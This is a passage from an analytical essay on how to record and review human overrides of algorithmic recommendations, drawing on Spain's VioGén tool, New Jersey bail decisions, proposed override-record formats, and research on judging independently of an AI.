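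A rule that lets officers raise a risk level but not lower it rests on a moral judgement that leaving a woman in danger is worse than protecting one who turns out to be safe. It also stops officers from acting on good evidence that a level is too high. They can redo the form to correct a wrong answer for up to 72 hours, after which the result becomes final. But if the form has no place for that evidence, they have to wait for a later reassessment.

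Separate rules apply when a woman repeatedly refuses protection. Officers can close her case if the risk is low or medium and no court order is in force. They must first look into why she is refusing, then record the specific grounds for closing the case and the efforts they made. They cannot close a high- or extreme-risk case on her refusal alone. Unlike these rules for decisions that could leave someone unprotected, the provisions on raising a risk level don't require a written reason.

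| Rule | Can people override? | Is there a log? | Do they have to give reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Yes, but usually with no minimum content | Only an explanation to an affected person who asks |
| New Jersey bail decisions | Yes | The written explanation serves as one | Yes |
| VioGén | Only to raise the level | The report to the court lists the form's answers and the result | Not under the provisions on raising a level, but yes for closing a case after a refusal |
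| Canada's questionnaire | It asks | It asks | It does not ask |

### Proposed formats for override records

Most recent proposals are more detailed than these rules. The simplest ones classify what the person did. *The Override Hierarchy*, by Hrozian and Chebotarova, proposes four responses for medical AI. A doctor who chooses "Defer" accepts the output but sends the case to colleagues for review. "Confirm" means signing for the output and taking responsibility for it. "Reject" sets the output aside without replacing it, and "Reverse" replaces it with a different decision. The doctor gives a reason for each reversal, and that reason goes to the people improving the system. Hrozian and Chebotarova make reasons optional for rejections because they worry that doctors forced to explain every rejection will dismiss alerts in bulk. They report no test of the scheme.

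The "Defer" option would suit a doctor who is unsure and currently has to click yes or no. The format fits bail decisions less well, because a judge cannot reject "detain" without releasing the defendant, so every rejection is also a reversal. The suggested reasons for a rejection are that the model is wrong, the context is inappropriate or the alarm is false. A doctor who accepts the prediction but disagrees with the trade-off would have to pick a misleading reason.

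*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) describes a similar record for managing chronic illness. Clinicians accept, modify or reject each recommendation, and the software stores both the original and what they did instead. A system could then learn from the differences. The paper presents this as a design for engineers to build.

The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for people who work with AI agents, has a fuller record. It keeps the agent's original output, each change, the result, the reviewer's name and reasons, any policies that apply, and the time. It also marks whether the reviewer reworded the agent's decision or replaced it with a different one, which is useful because a lawyer who tidies an agent's letter has not overruled it. But the protocol treats frequent replacements as a sign that the agent reaches wrong decisions, and judges could keep replacing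 "detain" with "release" for sole carers even if the risk estimates were accurate.

*CHAP*'s published example uses an invented reviewer named Alice, and the sample record in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) uses demonstration data about a machine fault. In that record, the system at first scores a faulty sensor slightly higher than a faulty linkage as the cause, at 0.91 to 0.84. The human reviewer rejects one argument for the sensor because it does not apply to that serial number, and adds evidence that replacing the sensor had not solved the problem. The sensor's score falls to −1.02, the linkage's stays at 0.84, and the reviewer approves the linkage as the cause.

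This format has an advantage over a comment box because it shows which objection the reviewer made and how far the corrections moved the result. It would work well for a wrong fact in a bail case, but it would be harder to use for the child's welfare, because someone would first have to decide how many points to take off the case for detention when a child would lose a parent. In the example, the same person makes all the changes and approves the decision, so nobody else checks the reasoning at that stage.

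In *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems*, Zoe Porter and colleagues (2023) adapt the assurance case from safety engineering to assess the ethics of a whole system. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that something like an aircraft is acceptably safe. Their version is meant to show that using an AI system in a particular setting is ethically acceptable. It covers benefits, harms, people's autonomy and whether all three are distributed fairly, and a regulator or other outsider can challenge any step. Porter and colleagues apply it to a hypothetical robotaxi service.

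Such an argument could have exposed the gap in the bail system before any judge used it, because the developers would have had to say how detention affects defendants' children. But the argument doesn't show what a judge did in a particular case. A court could use both the argument and override records, and repeated overrides for sole carers would be evidence against a developer's claim that the system treats families acceptably.

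### A sample record for the sole carer

The following record is an illustration, not a form that any court uses. It assumes that the law allows judges to consider harm to a defendant's family. It uses the thresholds worked out earlier, 35% for an ordinary defendant and 50% for the defendant in this example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Own judgement, saved before the recommendation appears | Risk about 30%. Release. The limit is 50% instead of 35% because the child has no other carer. |
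| System's recommendation | Detain |
| Judgement after seeing it | Risk about 40%, after checking two missed hearings that the system had counted. Release. |
| Consideration that prevailed | Harm to the child |
| Evidence for it | A social worker's statement from this morning |
| Had the system already used it? | No. The system has no field for dependants. The judge has not used the child to lower the risk estimate either. |
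| Why it prevailed | Jail would leave the child without a parent, and 40% is below the limit of 50%. |
| What would change the decision | A risk above 50%, or a relative who can look after the child |
| Reviewer | A second judge, who also reads a random sample of decisions to detain |

The judge raised the risk estimate from 30% to 40% after seeing the recommendation, so the override was not reflexive. The child became decisive only then, because the judge would have released any defendant at 30%, but at 40% only the higher limit for a sole carer justified release. If a grandmother came forward to care for the child, the limit would fall back to 35% and the judge's own reasoning would favour detention.

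A reviewer can test these entries against other cases. If the same judge had jailed another sole carer whose risk was 38%, the judge would have to point to a relevant difference or admit to treating two families unequally. The record can also include harm to someone outside the case, which the medical taxonomy has no category for.

But the form can't protect judges who answer honestly. In a court where judges may consider only flight risk and danger, an honest fourth entry would be an admission that the judge had broken the law. Judges there would probably write "family ties" instead, making the record less informative than its layout suggests.

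### Are the reasons invented afterwards?

A judge may decide by instinct and then look for a respectable reason. The Douglas County workers complained about old records only when a score disagreed with them. Some official explanations are also, by design, written after the decision. In *Baker*, an appeals court noted in April 2017 that the explanation was missing, and seven weeks later the Supreme Court ordered the trial court to write it. By then the prosecutors had appealed, so the judge had a strong incentive to give reasons that would survive the appeal.

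*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) argues that an explanation must record the reasoning as it happens rather than summarize it afterwards. The first entry in the sample record does this. The judge set a higher limit for a sole carer before knowing that the system would recommend detention, so the judge could not have invented the reason in response to the recommendation. But the PSA's nine factors are public and an experienced judge can often guess the result, so a judge who wants to release someone could still record a reason in advance to justify it.

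A stated reason can be useful even if it did not cause the decision. The court in *Mercedes* asked whether the stated reasons supported release, and the answer doesn't depend on which thought came to the judge first. Someone worried about favouritism can also check whether the judge applies the reason consistently.

Researchers can't tell what influenced judges from the judges' explanations alone. In Dane County, researchers withheld the Public Safety Assessment in a random half of hearings and compared the decisions with those in the other half. A court could run the same comparison from time to time, and use written reasons to review individual cases.

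### Does paperwork discourage justified overrides?

*Learning from Disagreement* warns that even ten seconds of input per recommendation is too much for clinicians who handle dozens an hour. At 36 recommendations an hour, that adds up to six minutes. The paper therefore proposes responses that take one or two clicks, which leaves little space for explaining an ethical concern. Bail judges make fewer decisions, and each one can put a person in jail, so a few minutes of writing is easier to justify.

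Scrutiny from superiors can deter people from overriding a recommendation more than having to write down their reasons does. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads and little guidance. It also says some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from higher officials, which left advisers in those offices with almost no real power to override the algorithm.

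In the earlier calculation for the sole carer, any fixed burden above 0.4 made the judge choose detention. A form that judges must fill in whether they accept or reject the recommendation, like RECORDS, removes the difference in writing time. But rejections still get more scrutiny if supervisors read only those. To remove that difference too, supervisors would have to question both kinds of decision at similar rates.

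A fixed burden is a poor way to prevent bad overrides, because it deters a judge with a moderate, justified concern about a child but not one who is very confident and wrong. Supporters of deference may still see the deterrent as a benefit, since Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges made decisions less accurate by overriding the algorithm.

A better rule would base the amount of explanation required on how the decision affects people. Spain asks officers for detailed grounds when they withdraw protection at a woman's request. A bail court could ask for the fullest reasons whenever a judge jails someone, even if the system recommended it. Releasing a sole carer would then take less writing than detaining them. Prosecutors might object that this favours release, but New Jersey law already presumes release for most charges.

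### Does recording only overrides hide bad agreement?

In an audit of VioGén, Eticas (2024) reports that officers leave the system's risk level unchanged 95% of the time, a figure it took from a 2014 study. The EDPS repeats the figure as a finding of an outside audit and suggests that it raises doubts about whether officers exercise independent judgement. Because the figure comes from 2014, it doesn't describe the 2020 procedures or the current ones.

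An upward-only rule also makes such a figure hard to interpret. Suppose officers think the level is too low in 5% of cases and too high in another 5%. They can change only the cases where it is too low, so the records show 95% agreement even though the officers disagreed in 10% of cases. The figure also doesn't show whether they thought carefully about the cases where they agreed.

Reviewing only the overrides can miss many mistakes. If officers accept 950 of 1,000 results and 10% of those are wrong, a reviewer who reads only the 50 overrides will miss all 95 mistakes. Reading a random tenth of the accepted cases would find nine or ten of them, which might be enough to reveal a pattern. The EDPS cautions that such sampling usually happens after the decision has taken effect, and that people outside the sample may never learn of an error in their case. It recommends more checks where the risk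 is high or the system's confidence is low.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives air traffic control as an example of a workplace that already logs every action. Controllers can accept, change or override an AI's suggestion, and their systems record what they do along with their conversations with pilots. An investigator can therefore reconstruct a bad acceptance as easily as a bad override, but the log does not contain the controllers' unspoken reasons.

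The companion case to *Mercedes* shows why reasons for agreeing with a recommendation can matter. Hassan Travis had the lowest possible scores for missing court and for new crime, but his first-degree robbery charge triggered a recommendation against release. The trial judge detained him and listed the recommendation among several reasons. The New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that a recommendation based only on the type of charge cannot justify detention by itself, except for murder and crimes that carry a life sentence. It allowed people already in jail to reopen their cases if the judge had relied solely on such a recommendation. If a judge had written only "recommendation accepted", nobody could be sure what else the judge had considered.

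Asking people to write a paragraph every time they agree with a recommendation would mostly produce standard phrases. Recording their own numerical risk estimate takes less effort and may be more informative. If a judge's estimates are usually about 20% but jump to 40% whenever the system recommends detention, an auditor can see that the system has a strong influence. The auditor would still have to check outcomes to learn whether it helped.

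A second reader from the same organisation may also miss some problems. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research service with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Two colleagues can share that priority, so courts and agencies also need outside reviewers.

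### Letting the person and the machine judge separately

A first estimate helps an auditor only if the organisation keeps a record of it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose making the first estimate part of the decision. A person and an AI judge each case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides. The method resembles Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement, except that the first person never has to respond to the AI's answer.

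Berger and colleagues tested the new method on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrest. They took answers that people had given without AI and calculated what every possible pair would have decided under the method. In all ten datasets, these decisions were more accurate than those of people who had received AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall.

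The gain comes from the cases where the AI and the person disagree, about 34 in a typical 100. The AI is right in about 21 of these and wrong in about 13. People who receive advice tend to keep their first answer. They adopt the AI's correct answer 34% of the time and resist its wrong answer 80% of the time, so they decide about 18 of the 34 cases correctly. The second person sides with a correct AI 71% of the time and against a wrong one 47% of the time, and so decides about 21 correctly.

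The method does about 12 points worse than ordinary advice when the AI is wrong and about 10 points better when it is right. The AI was right in 77% of these cases. If those two gaps stayed the same, the advantage would disappear once the AI's accuracy fell to about 53%. The method also did worse in three of 16 comparisons with AI that explained its answers. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task at which people working alone were barely better than chance.

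It also needs a second person to break the tie in 22% to 49% of cases. Berger and colleagues suggest giving that role to senior staff, since a strong second judge improves the result considerably. But in their calculations, the second judges did not know they were breaking a tie. A senior doctor who knows that a colleague and a machine disagree might examine the case more carefully or simply side with the colleague. Only a trial in a working hospital or court could show which happens.

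All these tasks had right answers, so the results don't show how to settle an ethical disagreement. If a judge favors release because the defendant has a child, and the system recommends detention because of a criminal record, the two conclusions address different questions, and a second judge's vote would not show which was right about the risk. Agreement has a similar weakness, because a judge who never asked about dependants could agree with a system that has no field for them, and the child would go unnoticed.

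A court could avoid mixing the two questions by using the method only for the prediction. In the sole carer's case, a second judge would estimate the risk without seeing the first judge's figure or the system's output, and the first judge would still make the decision about the child. If the second estimate was 60%, the first judge would have to reconsider, because the recorded limit for this defendant was 50%.
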